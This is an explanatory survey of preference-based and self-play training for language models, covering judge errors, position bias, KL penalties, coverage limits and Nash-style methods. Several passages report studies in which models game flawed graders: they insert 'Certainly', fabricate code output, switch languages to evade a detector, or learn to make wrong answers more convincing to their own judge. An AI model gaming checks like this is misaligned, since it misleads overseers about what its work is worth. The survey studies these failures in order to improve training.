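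Systematic errors depend on what the response looks like, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums with several decimal numbers, where they could check every answer. They trained two small models using a program that marked answers right or wrong, and deliberately added faults to it. This training has no opponent, but its payoff goes wrong in the same ways as a judge's.

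When the program that checked answers accepted a random 20 per cent of wrong answers, or rejected half of the correct ones, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as they did without errors. They were also only delayed when the program rejected correct answers systematically, even when it rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

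The program did lasting damage when it systematically accepted wrong answers. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly all answers passed by about step 50, which left the model little to learn from, and its accuracy stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct work, and accuracy also levelled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero as the model started to write code that it could not run and make up the output.

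The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues also had the program accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models did worse, apparently because the fault pushed all their estimates in one direction.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, changing only how a program checked their answers. The task was to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The lenient program checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. The strict program first renamed the trains, so a list failed but a real rule still worked. The model trained with the lenient check scored increasingly higher on that check than on the strict one, while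 the model trained with the strict check scored nearly the same on both.

### A model that grades its own mathematics

When a model trains on its own judgements, the judge has no answer key. Zhou (2026) measured the effect of this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by hiding an answer key from both the model and its judge.

The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and then graded each answer without seeing the solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other without fitting a separate reward model. The cycle then ran once more with the updated model. Zhou calls this self-play, although the copy of the model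 grades single answers instead of acting as an opponent.

On 1,319 new problems, the judge's approval rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, averaged over three runs, while accuracy measured against the hidden key fell slightly from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent.

The gap follows from how the judge treats right and wrong answers:

approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

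Before training, 20.9 per cent of the model's answers were right, and the judge accepted 96.4 per cent of right answers and 65.1 per cent of wrong ones. These figures give an approval rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, as observed. After training, in the run for which Zhou gives the detailed rates, 20.2 per cent of answers were right, and the judge accepted 96.5 per cent of right answers and 90.6 per cent of wrong ones, so approval was 0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.918. Nearly the whole rise comes from wrong answers that had become more convincing. Approval already exceeded accuracy by 51 points before training, because the judge was lenient and the model was weak. Training added the other 23 points of the final 74-point gap.

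To test whether the judge caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge, not DPO.

One might expect judges from other developers to catch the errors. Zhou had several of them grade the same answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
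|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The strict panel in the last row accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the average over three runs was higher, at 65 per cent. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted 47 per cent, the product of their individual acceptance rates, so shared mistakes account for only part of the failure. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, it ended up accepting 73 per cent of wrong answers, and a larger judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

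These results come from conditions where the model could return only an answer and a short justification, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

| Setting | Accuracy before | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
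| Word problems, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions | 89.3% | −4.1 points | – |

The gap in the middle row is small because there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted more than half of them. A large gap can also appear without suppressed reasoning. Zhou let a smaller model reason freely about programming problems, write 16 programs for each, and submit the one its own judge rated highest. Compared with submitting a single program, this widened the gap from 20 to 59 points but raised the share of programs that worked only from 27 to 29 per cent. The result also varies by chance. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, approval rose sharply in three runs out of five and not at all in the other two.

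### Solving the problem before grading it

Qwen3-4B, the judge, could solve 93 per cent of these problems when allowed to work on them, so it had the ability to spot the errors. When told to recompute the answer before grading, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. But when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. The judge could see the model's answer both times. Zhou concludes that a judge that starts from a proposed answer tends to rationalise it.

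The repair relies on a simple bound. If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes, which here was about 7 per cent of the time. An acceptance rate of 71.9 per cent proves that the judge's "own" solution was not independent.

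For the training reward, Zhou also used a strict version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers on the test problems, before or after training. However, the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The repair works only if the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. On the word problems, the judge had a large advantage because the policy couldn't reason at length. That advantage disappears for problems at the limit of what the best available model can do. The method also requires answers that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or advice.

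### Verdicts that depend on the order

A judge that favours an answer because of its position makes the payoff less accurate. It can also give probabilities for A beating B and B beating A that don't add up to 1, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, and the judge adds 15 percentage points to the first answer's chance of winning. It picks A 75 per cent of the time when A comes first, and B 55 per cent of the time when B does. If a developer computes each policy's payoff with its own response first, the two payoffs add up to 1.3 instead of 1. The payoffs no longer cancel in the sum of the players' regrets, so low regret no longer shows that the average policies are near an equilibrium. If player 1's response always comes first, the payoffs do add up to 1, but player 1 wins 65 per cent of the time with an identical answer. The game is then not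 symmetric, so a single copy of the model can't represent both players.

The correction is to ask twice. Write J(y, y′) for the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first, and use

corrected preference for y = [J(y, y′) + 1 − J(y′, y)] / 2

In the example, this gives (0.75 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The two numbers add up to 1 for any judge, because swapping y and y′ in the formula changes a result of p to 1 − p.

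How much the order of the answers matters depends on the judge. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order for seven language models and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same question was repeated. The two judges from 2024 changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in 100, and the five from 2026 changed at most 6. But all eight typed decision models they tested showed the bias. These are a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text.

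Older and smaller models, which are cheap enough to judge millions of comparisons, can be far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that when the order of a pair was swapped, Llama3-8B failed to reverse its verdict properly 76 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25 per cent. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of summaries, compared with 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nearly all of Haiku's order-dependent verdicts favoured the second summary.

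Averaging restores the constant sum, but it can't recover a preference that is missing from the judge's verdicts. If the judge picks the first answer in both orders, the corrected preference is a tie. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show that this happens mostly when the answers are close in quality. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier, its verdict stayed the same after a swap in 96 per cent of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but in only 66 per cent of the closest. They argue that such flips do little harm to a ranking, because the distant pairs mostly determine it. The flips matter more in the preference game, where, without a KL penalty, even a narrow majority decides which answer the equilibrium gives. If the judge records that majority as a tie, the equilibrium can give either answer.

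Swapping the order of the answers also leaves in place every bias that comes from the answers themselves. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 per cent. The tone is present in both orders, so averaging the two results doesn't remove its effect.

### Confident verdicts between near-identical answers

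A preference model may also be far too confident. *S-SPPO* found that PairRM, the small network that SPPO used as its judge, often predicted a clear winner even when two responses meant practically the same thing.

A judge may prefer one of two responses that people like equally. This mistake is harmless when the game is solved exactly, as long as the judge treats the two responses alike in all other comparisons. It causes trouble in SPPO because the regression targets grow with the win rate's distance from 1/2. At the published step size of 1,000, a win rate of 95 per cent gives a target of 450, whether the response is much better than its rivals or differs from them only by a comma. Much of the training then goes into distinguishing responses that hardly differ.

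The remedy is to measure the similarity S of the two responses, from 0 to 1, with a separate network and shrink the lead accordingly:

adjusted win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 1/2)

At a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 95 per cent becomes 52.25 per cent, and the target falls from 450 to 22.5. Similarity doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so a pair's adjusted win rates still add to 1 and the game stays constant-sum. The method also pushes the network's internal representations of the two responses apart.

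With Llama-3-8B, plain SPPO's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, while the adjusted method's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. The paper overstates SPPO's 1.2-point decline by calling it a severe collapse, and with a Mistral model plain SPPO improved from 18.7 to 23.3. Adjusting the win rates alone raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 44.8 to 46.2 per cent. The adjustment has a drawback for tasks with exact answers, because two solutions that differ in one digit may look almost identical although only one is right.

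### What the KL penalty prevents

Developers usually protect against a bad judge by keeping the policy close to a reference model. If the reference model gives a bad response once in a thousand times, and the judge gives that response a constant lead of 45 percentage points, its odds against all the other responses together in the regularised game are (1/999) × exp(0.45/τ).

| Penalty weight τ | Share of bad responses | True win rate of an opponent who never gives them |
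|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.05 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| none | 100% | 95.0% |

The protection fails quite suddenly, at a weight of about 0.065 in this case. For a response that the reference model gives once in a million, the threshold is about 0.033. A developer who doesn't know the judge's worst errors, or how rare the responses that trigger them are, can't tell whether a given weight is above the threshold.

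When the judge gives scores instead of comparisons, even a strong penalty for moving away from the reference model can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can achieve any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. For example, suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's responses scores one million. A policy that raises this rate to one in 100,000 gains ten points on average, at a KL divergence below 0.0001. It otherwise behaves like the reference model and is no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty leads to better responses, but Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. The reward models they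 tested looked light-tailed.

The preference game rules out this extreme case because a win rate can't exceed 1. A response that appears once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the win rate. Comparisons have this advantage over unbounded scores, but the table above shows that a bounded payoff can still fail badly.

The penalty also does little to prevent errors that the reference model already makes often. DPO has a KL penalty built into its objective, but approval still rose in Zhou's experiment. The reference model was wrong on four problems in five, so the trained model could stay close to it and still give more convincing wrong answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that when the judge looks mainly at a short final answer, changing only that answer adds little penalty, because the penalty is summed over all the words. Liu and colleagues trained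 without a penalty because adding one had not improved their results. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

Correcting the payoff itself can work even if done only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty program with a perfect one in every tenth training step. Where accuracy had only stalled, this usually brought it close to the level of error-free training. The models kept producing whatever the faulty program rewarded, but they learned to combine it with correct answers. Where accuracy had collapsed, correct checks in every tenth step only slowed the decline, and preventing it required them in every second step.

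## What is lost when the moves are all possible texts?

Even a perfect judge can compare only the responses it is shown during training, a tiny sample of what a language model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible responses of 100 tokens. By comparison, heads-up limit hold'em poker has only about 3 × 10^14 decision points.

The number of rounds multiplicative weights needs to reach a given bound on regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Three moves need about a thousand rounds to bring the bound down to 0.05, and 10^470 moves need about 900,000. But in every round the learner has to know the win rate of every response and change every probability, which no computer can do for that many responses. A network learns from a few sampled responses instead, and its updates also shift the probabilities of all the others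 in ways the theorem doesn't cover. How close the result comes to an equilibrium depends on which responses are sampled and how well the network generalises from them.

### Data on the equilibrium alone are not enough

Suppose the learner has a fixed dataset and can't ask for more. If there is only one decision-maker, the data need to cover only the best policy, because a cautious algorithm can assume the worst about everything else. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that this is not enough in a two-player zero-sum game. In their counterexample, player 1 wants a high payoff and player 2 wants a low one:

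| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | no data | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ against b₁ if the missing payoff is 0, and a₂ against b₂ if it is 1. The data cover the equilibrium in both cases, but no amount of data is enough to tell the two games apart. Whatever policies an algorithm picks, their duality gap (the sum of the two players' exploitabilities) is at least 0.25 in one of the games.

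Cui and Du show that the data must cover each player's equilibrium policy against every policy of the other player, and that this coverage is sufficient. Later papers call this condition unilateral coverage. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that covering only the equilibrium is also not enough when the data are preferences. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a training method for language models, applies the condition to the preference game, where the data must compare the equilibrium's responses with every response an opponent could give.

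The Bradley-Terry model hides much of this difficulty. Suppose people prefer X to Y 60 per cent of the time and Y to Z 60 per cent of the time, and nobody has compared X with Z. The model predicts that they prefer X to Z 69 per cent of the time. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, they could instead prefer Z to X, and then a policy that always gives X would be exploitable. *REBEL* conjectures that allowing general preferences requires the stronger coverage condition.

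Unilateral coverage is a worst-case condition. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in some cases the data need to cover only one well-chosen response by the opponent, rather than every response. But developers can't check unilateral coverage in advance, because it depends on the equilibrium they are trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the assumption circular for this reason, and bases its own condition on the reference policy. Covering every pair of moves would avoid the circularity, but *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as rarely possible in practice, and it is infeasible for text.

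### A policy seldom samples what it has yet to learn

A language model can write new responses in every round, so developers aren't limited to a fixed dataset. Most methods sample these responses from the current policy, so the judge sees what the policy already tends to write. If the policy gives a response once in a million times, developers need about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a related limit for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the worst case, a method that learns only from the original policy's responses needs more data when those responses cover the target policy less well.

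A weak KL penalty can leave the equilibrium too far from the reference model for a learner to find. Suppose a response beats every other response 75 per cent of the time, and the reference model produces it once in ten billion samples. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium multiplies its odds by exp(0.25/0.01), or about 7 × 10^10. The response then makes up 88 per cent of the equilibrium policy's output, but a learner that starts from the reference model will almost certainly never sample it.

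Nan and colleagues prove a version of this for INPO, a method that updates the network directly from comparisons of its own samples. They construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs to get close to equilibrium grows like exp(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, even after nine billion samples, there is still at least a 50% chance that every policy INPO has produced is far from equilibrium.

Their remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to explore. In each round, the explorer looks for responses on which the current policy and some alternative could still differ most, given the data so far. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, it tries responses that copies of the policy would not, but it looks for uncertainty instead of wins. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential growth. Their proof assumes that a finite set of candidate policies contains the equilibrium, as well as every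 exact update until the policy is very close to that equilibrium. The proof also requires ever larger batches of samples, and its guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies or the best of them.

For language models, DENPO replaces the explorer with an approximation that takes less computation. The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times per setting and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its responses on AlpacaEval, corrected for length. With the default step size, DENPO scored 44.3 per cent and INPO 45.8. With steps eight times as large, DENPO rose to 47.9, while INPO fell to 26.8, below the original model's 28.6. DENPO clearly tolerates larger steps, but exploration may not be the reason, because the method also adds a term that holds each policy close to the previous one. The benchmark also doesn't measure the distance from equilibrium. INPO improved the model by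 17 points with τ = 0.0025, a value at which the theorem's game would require more than 10^42 samples. This suggests that ordinary prompts are much easier than the worst case.

### Direct Nash Optimization on paper

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, present one method in both a theoretical and a practical version, which makes the distance between the two unusually easy to see. The theoretical version, DNO, uses the same update as SPO:

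new π(y) ∝ old π(y) × exp(P(y ≻ old π) / η)

Here η divides the win rate, so a larger η means a smaller step. If every update is exact, the average of all the policies converges to an equilibrium of the preference game.

To approximate the update with a network, DNO compares two responses at a time, so that the sum over all possible texts cancels. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the network learns to make the left side match the right:

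σ(η × [log(new π(y) / old π(y)) − log(new π(y′) / old π(y′))]) ≈ σ(P(y ≻ old π) − P(y′ ≻ old π))

Rosset and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update is at most proportional to C/N, where N is the number of sampled pairs. The coverage coefficient C is large when the learned and exact policies differ on responses that the sampled pairs rarely contain. In the worst case C depends on the least well covered response, but they expect it to stay moderate because fine-tuning does not change a language model's behaviour much. That is plausible for small updates, but it also means assuming that the model will not need to learn anything it hardly ever writes.

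They concede that it is "unrealistic to deploy" the mixture of all policies, and offer a second guarantee for individual updates:

P(new π ≻ old π) ≥ 1/2 + η KL(new π, old π)

Each exact update therefore produces a policy that beats the previous one, but this doesn't guarantee progress toward the equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, each new policy also beats the last, yet play spirals away from the equilibrium.

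### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

In the practical version, the model writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts per round. GPT-4 Turbo adds a response of its own and then rates all six on a scale up to 6. The method keeps pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and leads by at least two points, or by one if the model itself wrote the better response. It then trains the network on these pairs with the DPO loss:

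−log σ(η × [log(new π(better) / old π(better)) − log(new π(worse) / old π(worse))])

Almost every part of the theorem has changed along the way:

| In the theorem | In the practical version |
|---|---|
| The update uses exact win rates against the current policy | One model rates a handful of responses |
| The opponent is a copy of the current policy | A stronger model writes one of the six responses |
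| Every response's probability changes as the formula requires | Training uses pairs with a large gap in ratings, including some from earlier rounds |
| The target for each pair depends on the difference in win rates | The target is always a certain win for the better response |
| The first policy gives every text the same probability | The first policy is a fine-tuned model |
| The number of rounds grows until the average converges | There are three to six rounds |
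| The result is the average of all policies | The result is the policy that does best on validation data |

Starting from a fine-tuned model is sensible, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. The ratings matter more, because each response gets a single score, which would erase any cycle of preferences among the six responses before training starts. The practical version therefore loses the ability to handle such cycles, which was the reason for using a game.

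The DPO loss also gives the network no point at which to stop. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the target in the exact method never exceeds σ(1), about 0.73. Once the network reaches that target, the pair produces no further update. The DPO loss uses a target of 1, so it keeps falling as the network pushes the two responses further apart, without limit. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying the win rates and η by the same constant leaves the exact update unchanged and moves the targets closer to 1. But a larger constant requires more data, so they keep only pairs with a large margin. This justification works if a two-point lead in the ratings corresponds to a large lead in win rate.

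Three rounds are also far too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. Even in a game with only three moves, the classical regret bound after three rounds exceeds 1, the largest possible loss.

In the largest run, the recipe raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the main benchmark from 10.8 to 33.1 per cent over six rounds. The same run gained only 0.09 points on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10. In a smaller run, the average response grew from 162 to 671 words after one round and then shrank to 361. Rosset and colleagues describe the temporary increase in length as computation wasted on a "spurious signal".

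### The 2026 replication

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the practical version from its published description and reported similar gains on other models. GPT-4o, as the teacher, wrote the extra response and rated all six. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and that of an older Mistral model from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. Average response length increased again, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

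GPT-4o was the judge in this evaluation as well as the teacher and the opponent, so the students may have learned to write better or only to write more like GPT-4o. Llama 8B gained 13.6 points when GPT-4o did the rating during training, but 8.4 when Llama 3.1 70B did. Tsai and colleagues can't tell whether this is because GPT-4o rates more accurately or because it gives higher scores to students it has taught.

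They also removed parts of the method one at a time, in a separate set of runs where the full method scored 43.9 per cent. Without the teacher's responses, the score fell by 6.9 points. One explanation is that self-play alone can't supply these responses because the model would rarely write them. But the win rate before correction for length fell by only 0.9 points, so most of the responses' apparent benefit depends on that correction. Varying the number of the model's own samples between one and seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points, with no trend, although the number of training pairs changed too.

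A run that dropped the pairs from earlier rounds scored 9.9 points lower than a matched run that kept them. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the model may return to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised. AlphaStar's developers countered similar forgetting by keeping old opponents. Keeping old pairs takes fewer resources, but it doesn't turn the final policy into the average that the theorem describes.

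Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, in 2024, so differences of a few points could be chance. They never evaluated the average policy. The final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. A model that nearly matches one opponent could still lose heavily to another.

### Methods whose last policy converges

Several groups use methods whose last policy converges, as Nash-MD's does, so they don't need an average policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adapts DeepNash's method of solving one penalised game after another. Within each game, every update shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a constant factor. The solutions to these games converge to an equilibrium of the original game, but the theorem gives no rate for this convergence. The proof assumes that training can set each of the policy's probabilities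 freely.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, make the policy look one step ahead. With μ as the reference model and η as an ordinary step size, each round has two updates:

trial π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η P(y ≻ π))

new π(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η P(y ≻ trial π))

The second update starts again from the old policy, but uses win rates against the trial policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this reverses the outward drift even without a penalty. With starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and a step size of 1, a plain update raises the exploitability from 0.25 to 0.30. The two-step update lowers it to 0.23, and repeating it lowers it to 0.13.

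Zhou and colleagues prove that the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast, and that reaching an exploitability of about ε in the original game takes roughly 1/ε updates. If the win rates contain random errors, the policy remains at a distance from the regularised equilibrium proportional to the errors' variance divided by ητ², so a weak penalty (small τ) makes the method sensitive to noise. The proof assumes that every response has its own parameter. The update for networks also requires sampling responses uniformly from all possible texts. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) object in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this is impractical when the moves are sentences.

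Tiapkin and colleagues come closest to a theorem about neural networks. They first analyse plain self-play with gradient steps, where changing one parameter can affect many responses. Their proof requires a strong enough KL penalty because the best response changes whenever the policy does. To remove this requirement, they add a second penalty for moving away from an anchor, which is a recent version of the policy. They solve this easier game approximately, then update the anchor. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a slowly moving average of the network's parameters as the anchor.

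| Method | What the last policy converges to | Policies the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | an equilibrium of the original game, with no overall rate | probabilities that training can set directly |
| EGPO | the regularised equilibrium, exponentially fast | a separate parameter for every response |
| Theoretical version of Nash Prox | the regularised equilibrium, up to an approximation error | separate parameters, or networks that meet certain regularity conditions |

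Among other things, the regularity conditions require that the gradient be small only when the policy is nearly optimal, apart from an error due to the network's limits. Nobody has shown that a large language model satisfies these conditions. The constants in the bounds can also depend on the smallest probability that the reference model assigns to any response, which is at most 10^−470 for 100-token responses.

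Tiapkin and colleagues first tested a neural policy in an artificial game, where they could compute the distance from the regularised equilibrium. Nash Prox came closest to it, while EGPO's two-step update was no longer enough to keep training stable. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and had a larger Gemma model judge the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO, which is plain self-play with a KL penalty, in 56 per cent of comparisons. It beat online DPO, which isn't designed to solve the preference game, in 53 per cent. They left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this second experiment because each configuration would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours.

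### Solving a small game for each prompt

Another way to avoid updating 10^470 probabilities is to wait for the prompt and solve a game among a few responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for models whose parameters developers can't change. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N responses from the model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, computes an equilibrium of the resulting table and samples its answer from that equilibrium. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, finds the equilibrium by self-play and returns the average policy. Averaging is easy here because the policy is a list of N probabilities.

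The classical theory applies almost unchanged within the sample, but an opponent can give a response outside it. If 1 per cent of the model's responses would beat the chosen mixture, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. A larger sample lowers that chance, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size.

Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by 3εC if N is at least 4 ln(2/ε) × C. ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the original model, and C is one divided by the smallest probability the original model gives to any response. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

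If a model has a thousand equally likely responses, C is 1,000. The bound is then below 1, the largest possible gap, only if the preference model's error is below about 0.03 percentage points. For all 100-token texts, C is at least 10^470, and the bound is meaningless. A guarantee against opponents who write roughly what the model writes would need far less coverage. In experiments on three datasets, both methods still improved substantially on the original model, and on summaries they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

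### How exploitable are the trained models?

Researchers could test a trained model's exploitability directly by freezing the model and training an opponent to beat it, as was done with KataGo. This should be easier than solving the game, because each response has a fixed win rate against a frozen model, and ordinary reinforcement learning can use that win rate as its reward. If the opponent wins 60 per cent of comparisons under a given judge, the model's exploitability under that judge is at least 10 percentage points.

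None of these studies reports such a test on a language model. Wang and colleagues measured the duality gap in Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, and Tiapkin and colleagues measured suboptimality in artificial games. For language models, the evidence is benchmark scores and win rates against a few other models, which were not trained to exploit the model being tested.

Nash Prox wins 56 per cent of comparisons with online IPO, so the online IPO policy is exploitable by at least 6 points under the judge that made the comparisons. This was not the judge used in training, so part of the loss may come from differences between the two judges' preferences. An opponent trained to beat the model should therefore be tested first under the training judge, where an equilibrium policy would hold it to at most 50 per cent. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, the test must also penalise both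 policies for moving away from the reference model, because a regularised equilibrium can lose when the penalty is left out. As in chess, a failed attack would be little evidence that the model can't be exploited, since the opponent may never try the responses that would win.

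## What happens when the other party is a partner and not an opponent?

In the preference game, two copies of a model are opponents, and the user only judges their responses. This suits a request that needs a single answer. In a longer conversation, the user supplies details, corrects misunderstandings and changes the request, so the user and the assistant succeed or fail together. Developers can still use self-play by having one copy of the model play the user, but the two copies then share a payoff. The minimax theorem therefore no longer guarantees either copy its equilibrium payoff regardless of what the other does.

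A program that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, but one that plans for a perfect partner can end up with far less than it planned for when the partner makes a mistake. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program picks the branch where a perfect partner would earn them both 8 points, and both get 1 because the human makes a mistake.

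### Ten levers and a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and look alike, and the tenth pays 0.9.

Whenever both players choose the same lever, they are at an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Unlike the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, these differ in value and are not interchangeable. Nine are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9, and a policy from one equilibrium scores nothing when paired with a policy from another.

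Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, since two copies of a program can easily coordinate on the same one. The program scores a perfect 1 in training. When it is paired with a program that someone else trained in the same way, the two choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Two players who both choose the odd lever score 0.9, but self-play never settles on that lever.

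The regret argument also fails, because with a shared payoff the players' earnings no longer cancel when their regrets are added. Suppose two learners both choose the first lever in two thirds of the rounds and both choose the second in the rest. They earn 1 every round, while the best fixed choice would have earned each of them 2/3, so neither has any regret. But if each draws independently from its average policy, they match only 5/9 of the time, and either could raise this to 2/3 by always choosing the first lever. The average policies are therefore not an equilibrium. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that no-regret learning does guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium in general, meaning a pattern of joint play from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. This guarantee does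 not cover how either learner would do with someone else.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes the partner during training. The program still plays with a copy of itself, but the game's interchangeable labels are shuffled at random for each player. It maximises

average over shufflings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where J is the payoff and φ(π) is the same policy with shuffled labels. If π always chooses the first lever, the shuffled copy is equally likely to choose any of the nine, and the average is 1/9. If π chooses the odd lever, shuffling makes no difference, because no other lever pays 0.9. Other-play therefore picks the odd lever.

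Hu and colleagues prove that if designers can't rely on labels, the best they can do is all use other-play. The guarantee holds only if they all use it. A program trained with other-play chooses the odd lever, and earns nothing with a partner from ordinary self-play.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about colours and ranks, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Because hints are scarce, good players also agree on what a hint implies, for example that a card is safe to play.

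Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random starts each. Each agent averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself, but pairs of different agents averaged only 2.5 because they had invented incompatible codes. For example, one agent gave a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

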